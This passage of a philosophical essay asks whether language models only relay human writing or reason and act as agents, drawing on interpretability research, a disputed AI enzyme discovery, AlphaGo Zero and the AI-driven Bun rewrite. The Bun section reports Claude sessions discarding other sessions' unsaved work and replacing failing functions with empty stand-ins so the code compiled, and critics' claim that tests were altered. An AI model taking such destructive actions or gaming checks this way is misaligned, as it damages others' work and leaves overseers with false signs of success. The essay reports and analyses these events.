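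Farrell describes an example from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who think of a chatbot as playing a role. A person playing Twenty Questions chooses an object before the first question. According to Shanahan and his co-authors, a model can answer every question without having chosen an object, and settle on one only at the end. If it settled on a teapot, it would then be wrong to say that it had a secret belief about a teapot from the start. Interpretationism could therefore support attributing an intention in the Robespierre case but not in this one.

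Farrell also describes an objection from the opposite direction, which Leif Weatherby makes in *Language Machines*. Weatherby treats language as a system whose most important features don't depend on the world it describes or on anyone's intentions. If he is right, a model produces culture rather than only transmitting it. He thinks we can accept this without crediting the model with intelligence.

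### What happens inside a model

Shalizi denies that language models have beliefs and desires, and he also writes that they aren't "reasoning systems, or planning systems, or anything of that sort". He attributes any appearance of reasoning to the way they produce text, one piece at a time from the pieces before it.

He also says the case for calling models cultural technologies doesn't depend on how they work inside. This is true of the relation between users and authors, since a model can connect a job applicant with what earlier applicants wrote, whatever its mechanism. But whether a model plans depends on what happens inside it.

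We can't answer that question from the statistical description, which covers what training aims at but not how the model achieves it. The correct continuation of "48 × 73 =" is 3,504. Nobody has written out every possible multiplication, so a model that reliably completes new ones must have some way of working them out, even though it is still sampling likely text. Similarly, a record of how often a doctor gives each answer to each question wouldn't show that she answers without thinking.

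In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They built a more readable approximation of the model, made of "features" that each tend to respond to one idea, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected one another, then altered the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its answers changed as they expected.

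Lindsey and colleagues had a language model name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Texas became active on the way to the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore worked out an intermediate step that was not in the question and used it to get the answer, rather than relying only on how often "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together.

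In another test, the model had to continue a rhyming poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before it wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In this case the model chose a word in advance and wrote a line that ended with it, which is a simple form of planning.

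Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One part of it estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. This explanation followed what people write about addition but didn't describe the method the model had used. So at least some of what training puts into a model is not a copy of what people have written about the subject.

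This evidence has limits. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that one model sometimes reasons in two steps or plans a line ahead, but not how often. Still, changing the model's activity and getting the predicted answer is much better evidence than finding that a feature is active.

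A defender of Shalizi could reply that a card catalogue can also take two steps. The card for Dallas refers readers to the card for Texas, which lists Austin as the capital. The defender could also say of the poem that human poets often choose a rhyme first, so a program that imitates their poems well may have to do the same. These replies may well explain where the model's abilities come from, but they don't show that it lacks them, since a student who learns from her teacher to choose the rhyme first is still planning when she does it.

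Shalizi could also reserve the word "planning" for pursuing goals of one's own. The rhymes would then not count as planning, but his claim would be about agency rather than how models work. Most people would say that a chess program plans when it searches several moves ahead, even though it did not choose to play chess.

In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi accept that a model uses simplified internal representations, and say researchers often can't tell what these represent. They also cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues to support the claim that models increasingly become "hot messes" as they continue to reason. This is a reason not to trust a model with a long task, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason. A person who loses track halfway through a long calculation has still reasoned up to that point.

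### Training on outcomes

Companies keep training a model after it has learned to predict text. Farrell and colleagues describe how tens of thousands of workers rate models' answers so that this training can favour the kind of answer people prefer. The training changes which answers the model is likely to give, but the standard for a good answer still comes from people's judgements.

Shalizi recognises in a footnote that a developer can deliberately train a model to produce a different distribution from the one in its training text. He describes a hobbyist who had come to train an image model of an invented world almost entirely on pictures from its own earlier versions. The hobbyist still had a great influence on the result by choosing the pictures, but the model was no longer reproducing what other people had put on the Internet.

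Training on outcomes moves a model further from only passing on human writing. A developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. The model writes these attempts itself, and nobody needs to read them.

Suppose there are two ways to solve a kind of problem. The common one appears in 90 per cent of the relevant human text but works only 20 per cent of the time, while the rare one appears in 10 per cent and works 80 per cent of the time. A model that used each as often as people do would succeed in

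0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

or 26 per cent of cases. Training on outcomes would push it towards the rare method, and its success rate could approach 80 per cent. Reproducing human frequencies would then be a mistake, so Shalizi's account of what training aims at no longer fits.

This kind of training also weakens Gopnik's point that models can't try things out, because it adds trial and error to imitation. A program either passes its tests or fails them, whatever people have written about it. The model still doesn't handle cups or blocks, and it gets no feedback on questions that a computer can't check.

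A defender of the claim can answer that both methods in the example were already in the human text, so training only changed how often the model used them. More generally, a model has to produce a successful attempt before training can reinforce it. In many cases, training may only change how often a model uses methods it already had. But after many rounds, a model could combine steps in ways that appear in none of the texts, and it would have learned from tests, rather than from an author, that the combination worked.

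In 2017, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, without studying any human games, so it was not passing on what chess players had written. People still supplied the rules and the aim of winning, and few concluded that AlphaZero had a mind. If language models learn more in this way, the claim that all their content came from people will become harder to defend, but this alone won't show that they understand anything.

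Shalizi thinks a language model lacks even the kind of goal a thermostat has. This is plausible for a program that only continues text, since no result counts as success for it while it is running. It is less plausible for a model that has learned to pass tests and that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again until the program works.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) say that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", because the optimising happens during training, when an outside procedure adjusts the parameters. They are right that something produced by optimisation need not pursue a goal. Natural selection improved birds' wings, but a wing doesn't try to fly. A model that keeps correcting a program it is writing to pass a set of tests does more than a wing, because it changes its behaviour in response to how far it still is from the result. However, people chose the tests,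 and whether a goal that came from training can be the model's own depends on which theory of agency one accepts.

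## The enzyme discovery of September 2026 and who made it

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude had discovered an unusual set of genes in viruses. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same genes for four years and described them to Claude. If his account is right, the model may have passed on a finding that people had already made.

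### What Anthropic's agents did

The genes include one for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, whereas cells usually copy in the other direction. This enzyme comes from jumbo phages, viruses that infect bacteria and have unusually large genomes.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed to have found that the enzyme's gene lies next to a gene for a protein of unknown function and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The array looks like part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that stores short pieces of viral DNA between repeats and uses RNA copies of them to recognise the same viruses later. Biologists have turned CRISPR into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic named its find ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

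Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describe the steps:

1. The scientists asked for interesting new reverse transcriptases from public DNA databases.
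2. About 950 agents, which are copies of the model that use software tools to carry out tasks, went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes.
3. The agents picked out about 3,500 candidates, reduced them to 20 and wrote a report on each.
4. One agent, working on raw DNA, flagged the repeats. It counted them, measured the gaps and searched the scientific literature for an earlier description.
5. Anthropic's scientists made the DNA in their laboratory and found that the array produces distinct short RNAs.

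The search took about 21 hours and 210 million tokens. That is roughly 1,000 tokens per enzyme, or a page or two of text, so the agents can't have examined most of the enzymes closely. They wrote their own software to explore the databases.

### What the Copenhagen group had already found

Most of the dates come from a New York Times report, which The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

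| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Mestre finds the enzymes in jumbo phages. An experiment records the viral RNA in a microbe that jumbo phages have infected. |
| 2023 | ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre advised, files for a patent that covers the enzymes and lists him as a co-inventor. Anthropic releases Claude. |
| 2023 to 2026 | Mestre's group uses Claude to write code and draft papers. He shares drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. |
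| About 2025 | The group uses the 2022 data to identify the RNA genes beside the enzymes, and shares this with Claude. |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic forms its biology research group. |
| 23 September 2026 | Anthropic announces ART. |
| 27 September 2026 | Mestre publicly disputes the claim. |

The four years therefore apply to the enzymes, which Anthropic agrees were already known. The dispute is about the array, which Mestre's group appears to have identified only about a year before the announcement, although elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* dates both findings to 2022. The group was ahead of Anthropic on either date.

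Mestre had not published any of this, but New York Times reporters reviewed messages, figures and other records of his research and his use of Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, also told them that he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years.

### How the finding might have reached the agents

A colleague who hears about a result will remember it and may mention it to someone else, but each conversation with Claude runs separately. What Mestre typed in Copenhagen was therefore not available to agents in California unless somebody moved it there. That could have happened if Anthropic had trained a later model on his conversations or if its biologists had read them. The company told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

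Outsiders can't check these statements, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making them. But NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that the company used Mestre's work. Mestre told CNN, in a report Scripps News carried in October, that he could not show it had.

By then he thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had known more and guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In his interview with elDiarioAR, he said they might have already known of the sequences and given the agents prepared data that would lead the agents to them.

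The scientists had relevant expertise. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The Irish Times reports that the scientists gave the agents five reverse transcriptases as examples and did not include the exact prompts in their report. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic says its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. Publishing the prompts and the agents' full logs would let other biologists judge whether Anthropic's account is true.

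The agents may also have found the array without help from Mestre's work. The repeats are in the phages' DNA. Mestre's group found them by analysing data, and a program with access to the same databases could find them too. elDiarioAR overlooks this when it writes that Mestre's private drafts were the only way the model could have had the information.

Mestre doubts that the agents could have managed this so quickly, because the enzymes are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence. He was also struck that the agents used the same 2022 experiment as his group. How much this coincidence matters depends on how likely the agents were to use that experiment anyway:

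odds after = odds before × P(same data | guided by his work) ÷ P(same data | not guided)

Suppose agents guided by his work would certainly have used this experiment. If there are so few experiments of this kind that unguided agents would have chosen it eight times in ten, the coincidence multiplies the odds of guidance by only 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). If it was one of twenty equally suitable experiments, the coincidence multiplies the odds by 20. A specialist could narrow this range by counting the suitable experiments.

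A shared mistake would be better evidence. Mapmakers have sometimes drawn streets that don't exist to catch rivals who copy them, because a surveyor who visited the place would not draw those streets. Similarly, if Anthropic's paper gave the same wrong number of repeats as one of Mestre's drafts, the phages' DNA could not explain the match. The resemblances Mestre has described so far are between results that both sides could have correctly got from the same data.

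Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model it trained before Mestre's group identified the array, using the same prompts and databases. If the older model also found the array, his work would not be needed to explain the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, since older models are generally less capable.

### Relaying, combining and discovering

A model relays a finding if it repeats what somebody has already stated. It combines findings if people have stated the parts and it draws a conclusion from them together. It makes a finding of its own if it gets the result from evidence that it has not seen anyone interpret.

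ART contains some of each. The agents had the enzyme from earlier research, and they presumably knew what a CRISPR array looks like because biologists have written so much about CRISPR. Recognising such an array beside the enzyme would then be applying familiar ideas. But the agent also needed the raw DNA, and a database can contain a sequence without recording everything that is true of it. Similarly, the first person to notice the outline of a buried Roman villa in an archived aerial photograph has found something, even though someone else took the picture.

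If the agent got from the raw DNA to the array without a hint, it did not relay Mestre's finding, even though he was first. Similarly, Carl Wilhelm Scheele produced oxygen before Joseph Priestley but published later, and Priestley discovered it without knowing of Scheele's work. Mestre's priority undermines Anthropic's claim to be first, but it does not show that the agents copied anything.

Some biologists deny that noticing the array was a discovery. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about a biologist's widely shared post, which argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

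By that standard, neither the people nor the programs at Anthropic have made the discovery yet, because Anthropic says the system's function is still unknown. The company thinks its early experiments suggest ART might be programmable, like CRISPR. Mestre says ART is nothing like CRISPR. He classes these enzymes as retrons, which make DNA from an RNA template that doesn't code for a protein, and thinks they could produce DNA in large quantities. Experiments would have to settle this.

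However, the history of CRISPR gives some support to counting the first step as a discovery. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, about twenty years before experiments showed that bacteria use them against viruses. Those researchers discovered the repeats, even though they did not discover the defence system. Sudre also saw a real change in how Anthropic's agents worked, because they had to judge what was interesting instead of analysing a dataset as instructed.

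From what both sides have disclosed, it seems most likely that Mestre's group identified the array first and that Anthropic's agents found it again in public data while working on a problem that expert biologists had set. This conclusion depends heavily on Anthropic's denial that it trained on Mestre's conversations, and evidence that it had would change it.

### AlphaGo Zero

The source of ART is hard to trace because the agents had access to so much human writing. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, had no access to human writing. It played Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. An earlier version, AlphaGo, learned partly from people's games and beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves, and learned only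 by playing against itself.

For each position, its neural network gave every possible move a probability, p, and estimated the result as a number, v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The program then looked ahead by simulating 1,600 continuations, which gave it a better set of probabilities, π. When the game was over, the actual result, z, was 1 or −1. Training adjusted the network to reduce

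(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty that kept the network's parameters from growing too large. The first part is small when the network has predicted the result correctly. The second is smallest when its probabilities match those from the search. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.1, but looking ahead raised it to 0.5. Training would push the network's own figure towards 0.5, and its next search would start from a better guess. Nothing in the formula refers to a move that a person has played.

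After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

DeepMind also trained a similar network on experts' games for comparison. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Playing well was therefore a different skill from reproducing what people do.

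AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered some standard sequences of corner moves that Go players had developed over centuries, and later came to prefer variations that human players had not known. It could not have copied the standard sequences, because it had never seen human games. The sequences are good play, so any sufficiently strong player may find them. This supports the possibility that the ART agents reached Mestre's result independently, since two searches of the same material can converge without contact. It doesn't show that they did, because the agents, unlike AlphaGo Zero, might have had access to Mestre's work.

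As with AlphaZero, people supplied the rules and the aim of winning. But the rules of Go had been known for thousands of years, and nobody had been able to work out the program's moves from them.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, along with a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts, but not all, include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI accepts that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

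Even a proof that passes the check may not prove the result in its title. Mathematicians don't know whether infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. If someone claimed to prove this but wrote "odd numbers" instead of "prime numbers" in the Lean version, the computer would accept a correct proof of something trivial. A mathematician has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

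Lean also can't check where a proof came from. The Irish Times reports that earlier in 2026, after OpenAI claimed to have solved a long-standing problem, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using the company's AI to work on the problem. A proof copied from his notes would pass Lean's check just as an original one would. To show that a result is new, somebody has to search the literature and find out what unpublished work the model might have had access to.

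The manuscripts are a less clear case than AlphaGo Zero because the model learned from human mathematics, so a new theorem may combine methods that people had already written down. But the combination can still be new, and mathematicians regularly get credit for theorems they prove with other people's methods.

### Why a new result does not prove a mind

If a result was in no human text, the relay argument's premise that the machine only selects and passes on what people have written is false for that result. This doesn't settle whether the machine has a mind, just as PageRank's ranking doesn't, because a calculator also gives sums that nobody has written down.

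Evidence of relaying would not settle the question either. If a researcher at Anthropic had read Mestre's draft and then announced the array as her own discovery, she would lose the credit and perhaps her job, but nobody would conclude that she had no mind. The dispute over ART is about credit and what companies do with their users' work. It matters a great deal to Mestre, who is moving his projects away from Claude, but its outcome would not show whether the agents understood anything.

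Someone who thinks the agents understood the result would need to show what they can do with it. A biologist who understands the array should be able to predict what will happen if half the repeats are missing, and should give up her explanation if the experiment contradicts it. Researchers could test the agents in the same way, using experiments whose results nobody knows yet. Success would be good evidence that the agents understand the system in the sense of being able to reason about it. It would not answer Searle's objection that a program could do all this by manipulating symbols without understanding them, and it would not show that the agents felt anything.

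Someone who denies that the agents have minds needs an argument that still works when a machine finds something for itself. Searle's argument is meant to apply to any program, however original its output. Another argument is that the agents had no goals of their own, because Anthropic's scientists decided what to search for, just as DeepMind decided that AlphaGo Zero should try to win. Someone making this argument has to explain what makes a goal one's own, since biologists often work on problems their employers chose.

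## Rewriting the Bun software with one engineer and about fifty AI workflows

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner kept dozens of sessions of Anthropic's Claude working for 11 days to translate Bun, a program he had created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of the Web, and consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner describes the process in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

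Sumner moved Bun from Zig to Rust because of how the languages handle memory. A Zig programmer has to state when the program should release each piece of memory it uses. If she forgets, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if she releases the same piece twice, the program may crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the remaining mistakes. Sumner thinks the translation would have taken three engineers who knew Bun well about a year.

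He used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run commands, and set up about 50 workflows in it. A workflow is a loop that hands out tasks to separate sessions of the model. Each session has its own text to work from and can't see the others' reasoning. At the peak, 64 sessions were running at once.

### One pipe, from instructions to repair

When Bun starts another program, it reads that program's output through a connection called a pipe, which it later has to close. Sumner shows what happened to the few lines of code that do this:

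1. Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig's habits in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. A workflow then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file.
2. One session, the implementer, had the original Zig code and the plan. It wrote Rust code that asked an outside library to close the pipe.
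3. The compiler accepted the code.
4. A second session, the reviewer, received only the changed lines and an instruction to assume that they were wrong. It pointed out that the library closes a pipe slightly later and then frees the memory itself, but that Rust would already have freed it by then. The library would be using memory that no longer belonged to it, and would then free it a second time.
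5. A small change told Rust to leave that memory alone.

The compiler could not have caught this mistake because it can't check what the outside library does with the memory. The reviewer had to combine knowledge of how the library behaves with knowledge of how Rust does.

Bun's own tests provided a further check because they are written in a third language and could run on both the old and new versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. According to Sumner, the final version passed 60,624 tests on one kind of Linux computer, and these made nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

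### What outsiders can confirm

Nearly all of these details come from Sumner, who has a stake in the story. Anthropic bought Bun, which Claude Code runs on, to speed up Claude Code's development. Sumner now works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. He discloses both facts at the top of his account. Anthropic also scheduled his talk about the rewrite at one of its own events.

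Other people have confirmed that the result exists and works. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, searched his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. Prisma, a company that had trouble with memory leaks in the old Bun, reports that the new one passed the same tests "perfectly". Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is scathing about Bun, which used to give his foundation $60,000 a year. But he admits that he had not thought the technology was good enough and that Sumner "did it".

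Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch mistakes in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old ones. The tests can still show that both versions behave alike in the cases they cover, but there could be new mistakes elsewhere. Sumner counts 19 that got through, all since fixed. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics also complained that the team had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Both statements could be true, since changing a test is different from skipping or deleting it.

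The cost is harder to check. Sumner says it was about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that this doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests. He also found that Bun's bot had 1,277 proposed changes awaiting a decision on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, when there was still no official release. The release came on 20 August, with *Bun 1.4* (2026).

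How much Sumner steered the work is the most important detail for the question of agency that readers can't check. Anthropic sells the model, which would look less capable if his account gave him more of the work. But he describes several occasions when he had to step in, and these are more believable because they don't make the product look better.

### The project as a distributed system

Hutchins would ask where the information was and how it changed form. Sumner's knowledge of the two languages became a conversation, then a guide, then part of the text given to each session. The compiler's errors, about 16,000 of them, went into a file, which a workflow sorted and shared out. Like the bearing log on the ship, this file let a new session continue where others had stopped. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so most of the knowledge gained during the project had to be in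 files or in Sumner's head.

Sumner kept authors and reviewers apart on purpose. He reasons that a person who has written code wants it accepted, and that a session behaves similarly. A reviewer that has never read the author's reasons can't be persuaded by them.

But the reviewers were sessions of the same model, so they may have had the same blind spots. If each reviewer misses a bug with probability p, the chance that both miss it is

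P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose that each misses one bug in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, r is 0 and both miss 4 per cent of bugs. If r is 0.5, they both miss 12 per cent, and if they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing.

One of the 19 mistakes shows what a shared blind spot might look like. Zig and Rust each have a command for checking that something is true, and the two look almost identical. Zig always runs the code inside the command's brackets, but Rust leaves out the command and everything inside it from the version that users receive. A necessary step was inside the brackets, so it ran while programmers were testing Bun but was missing from the finished product. The reviewers didn't catch this, though tired human reviewers might not have either.

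In *From Consumption to Reflection*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) also apply Hutchins's approach to language models. They count a model as a partner in a cognitive system because it reorganises problems and changes how people see them, although they think it has no goals or intentional mental states. They worry mainly that people and models share the same weaknesses, so errors grow as each confirms what the other has said. The same worry applies when a model reviews its own work.

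The biggest difference from the ship was how the arrangement improved. After the gyrocompass failed, each sailor made his own job easier and the team ended up with a better method, but Claude's sessions caused damage when they did what suited their own tasks. About two minutes into the main translation, one session ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes in a shared folder, including other sessions' changes, and another ran a command that discards such changes. Later, when the task was to get every part of the program to compile, sessions replaced the functions that failed with empty stand-ins, which could compile but didn't do what the functions were meant to do.

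Sumner dealt with such problems by having Claude change the workflow's instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. He banned the commands and told reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. The arrangement therefore improved because someone who understood the whole job was watching, though not all the time. Gergely notes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the sessions worked on compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, partly while Sumner and his team slept.

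### Who rewrote Bun?

Sumner writes "I rewrote Bun", but he also says that Claude wrote the code. We talk about buildings in the same way when we say that Christopher Wren built St Paul's Cathedral and also that the masons built it.

Sumner can't have checked everything himself. The rewrite added more than a million lines, and reading a million lines at one per second would take 278 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. He says he read a lot of the code and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences. His claim to have rewritten Bun depends mostly on his decisions, including which language and method to use and when the work was good enough.

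The best candidate for what did the cognitive work is the whole arrangement of Sumner, the sessions, the files, the compiler and the tests, because only the whole arrangement completed the rewrite in 11 days. The model's sessions produced nearly all of the code, but a model is a fixed set of numbers until somebody runs it, and another engineer could have used the same model for an unrelated task. Each workflow did only one stage of the job, such as fixing compiler errors.

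This does not show that the whole system was an agent. Its goal, a version of Bun in Rust, was Sumner's, and he was not firmly committed to it at the start. Techzine reports that on 5 May he was still telling other programmers the new code might never become part of Bun. A few days later, he had seen enough tests pass to decide to use it. No workflow could have made that decision, and nothing in his account suggests that the system as a whole had any goal he did not. The project would have stopped if Sumner had lost interest, whereas a company can keep to a plan after its founder does.

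The term "agentic tool" fits the individual sessions well. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) offer it in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. Calling a session an agentic tool doesn't settle whether it had goals or beliefs of its own. Philosophers answer that question differently because they disagree about what having goals or beliefs involves.

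### Predicting a session from its goals

Dennett's answer is a form of interpretationism, the view that Lederman and Mahowald applied to the name "Marion Starlight". We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict something's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks it really has those beliefs and desires if nothing simpler predicts its behaviour nearly as well.

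Sumner took this stance when he designed the reviews. "The Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted," he writes, while the one that reviews it wants to find faults. The reviews based on this idea caught faults, including the one in the pipe.

The stance also helps to show which things in the project might be agents. If we treat the whole system as one agent that wants to translate Bun, we can't explain why it threw away its own work in the first two minutes of the translation. The accident is easy to understand if we treat each session as an agent with its own task and little knowledge of the others, because one session could then discard another's work without realizing it.

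Block objects to this approach because two things can behave the same way for completely different reasons. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. We could predict its answers by treating it as an intelligent person, but it would only be looking them up.

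Such a machine could not exist, because there are far too many possible conversations to store. A session also could not have translated Bun by looking up each Rust file in a stored list, because nobody had written those files yet. But Block's machine only has to be conceivable to show that successful prediction and having a mind are different things. Someone who accepts this will want to know what happened inside the sessions.

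### States that represent and guide

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and whether the models also have the steady dispositions to act that beliefs and desires produce. They argue that models do have such internal states, according to several leading theories of representation, but they think the evidence about dispositions is inconclusive.

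The reviewer's comment about the pipe is the kind of behaviour they would want to explain. The reviewer combined two facts, when the library frees memory and when Rust does, and drew a conclusion that was not in the lines it had received. Anthropic's study of an earlier Claude model found an internal state for Texas that helped to produce the answer "Austin". Something similar may have happened here, but this is a guess, because Sumner's account doesn't describe the model's internal activity.

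The second test is harder to pass. A programmer who moves from writing code to reviewing it keeps most of her desires, such as to be paid and to go home at six. But Sumner could reverse what a session seemed to want by giving it a different instruction. One could answer that every session had the same steady desire to follow its instructions, which produced different behaviour in different jobs. The empty stand-ins fit this answer rather well, since they satisfied the instruction but weren't what Sumner wanted.

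The main objection to such accounts is that they may attribute beliefs to too many systems. An aircraft's autopilot has a state that represents its altitude and guides the plane up or down, but few people think the autopilot believes it is too low. Defenders of Goldstein and Levinstein can reply that belief requires more than a single link between a state and an action. My belief about the weather can affect whether I take an umbrella, water the garden or phone my mother, depending on what else I believe and want. The autopilot's altitude state isn't used in such varied ways. A session's states might be, since the same knowledge of Rust can help it write code, criticise it or explain it to a beginner. How many such connections belief requires is a matter of degree, and there is no threshold in the account.

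### Playing the reviewer

Shanahan would describe the sessions differently. He thinks of a model as playing a role, so the beliefs and desires we notice would belong to the characters. One session played an author who wanted to finish a file, while another played a suspicious critic. Sumner could easily swap these desires, as this view would lead us to expect, since an actor can switch roles without changing his own beliefs.

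The comparison with acting fits less well with what the critic did. An actor playing a surgeon doesn't operate on anyone, but the session playing a reviewer found a real bug. Playing a reviewer that well requires a reviewer's competence. Shanahan can accept this, because he warns that a system that only plays a role can still do real harm if it has access to email or a bank account. His view is about whose attitudes they are, and he doesn't think there is another self behind the roles with its own attitudes. But a human actor has beliefs apart from the part he plays. If the model has nothing that corresponds to them, it is less clear what we rule out by saying it is "only playing".

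Shalizi goes further and holds that a model told to be an agent only produces agent-like text, with no beliefs or goals behind it. In a footnote, he jokes that a model might have one goal, because if it ran forever, the prompt's influence would gradually fade and the text would settle into the model's own long-run pattern. He adds that this is not what people have in mind.

The difference between agent-like text and action is smaller in Claude Code than in a chat. The command that threw away unsaved work was a short line of text that a computer carried out. The results of each command also came back to the session and affected what it did next. Shalizi could answer that an ordinary script can delete files too, and nobody thinks the script has beliefs. He would be right that the consequences of a text don't show what produced it.

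Shalizi's claim that a model lacks even the kind of goal a thermostat has is harder to apply here. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and acts to reduce the difference. The workflow for compiler errors counted the errors, gave them to sessions to fix and repeated this until none were left. Shalizi could be right that the model by itself has no goal in this sense, but the workflow that runs it in a loop does. Thermostats don't have beliefs, so having this kind of goal gives the workflow only a minimal kind of agency.

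### Does an agent have to feel anything?

According to Dror and Harnad, only something that feels can think. If agency requires thought in this sense, Sumner is the only participant in the project we know to be an agent, even when the workflows run at night while he sleeps. He writes that before the rewrite he was tired of going to bed worrying about crashes, so he cared whether Bun worked. We have no similar evidence that a session cared whether its code was accepted, since a model can produce sentences about caring simply because people write them. Giere, who thought that only people were agents in such systems, would presumably have agreed that Sumner was the only agent here.

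The problem with this view is that plenty of action seems to need no feeling. An insurance company can plan for decades without feeling pain, and many people call it an agent. Freire and colleagues describe research in which people judge minds on two separate dimensions: agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain, hunger and pleasure. Someone can rate a thing high on the first and low on the second. This is evidence about how people use these concepts, so it can't show that agency without experience is possible. But anyone who says it is impossible needs to explain why feeling is necessary for having a goal, and not just for caring whether one reaches it.

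A defender might reply that this caring is what makes a goal one's own, and that without it a goal is only a setting somebody chose. That would explain why the company seems like a real agent (its directors and staff care) and the thermostat doesn't. It would also mean that we can't decide whether a session is an agent until we know whether it feels anything, which nobody knows how to test.

### What would have the beliefs?

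If one of the more generous accounts is right and the project contained beliefs that were not Sumner's, we would still have to say what had those beliefs. David Chalmers addresses this problem in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). To avoid assuming that models really believe things, he speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which something has if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had beliefs.

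The pipe example shows why the answer is not obvious. The implementer treated its code as correct, and the reviewer treated the same code as wrong. If these were beliefs of the model, meaning the numbers that training had fixed, then the model held both beliefs at once. It would also have held the beliefs from every other conversation that used the same numbers, which would make it a very odd sort of believer.

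The computer chips are no better a candidate for the believer. Companies often run many conversations on one machine, and they may move a conversation to another machine between messages. If the beliefs belonged to the chips, a user could write to one believer and get a reply from another without noticing.

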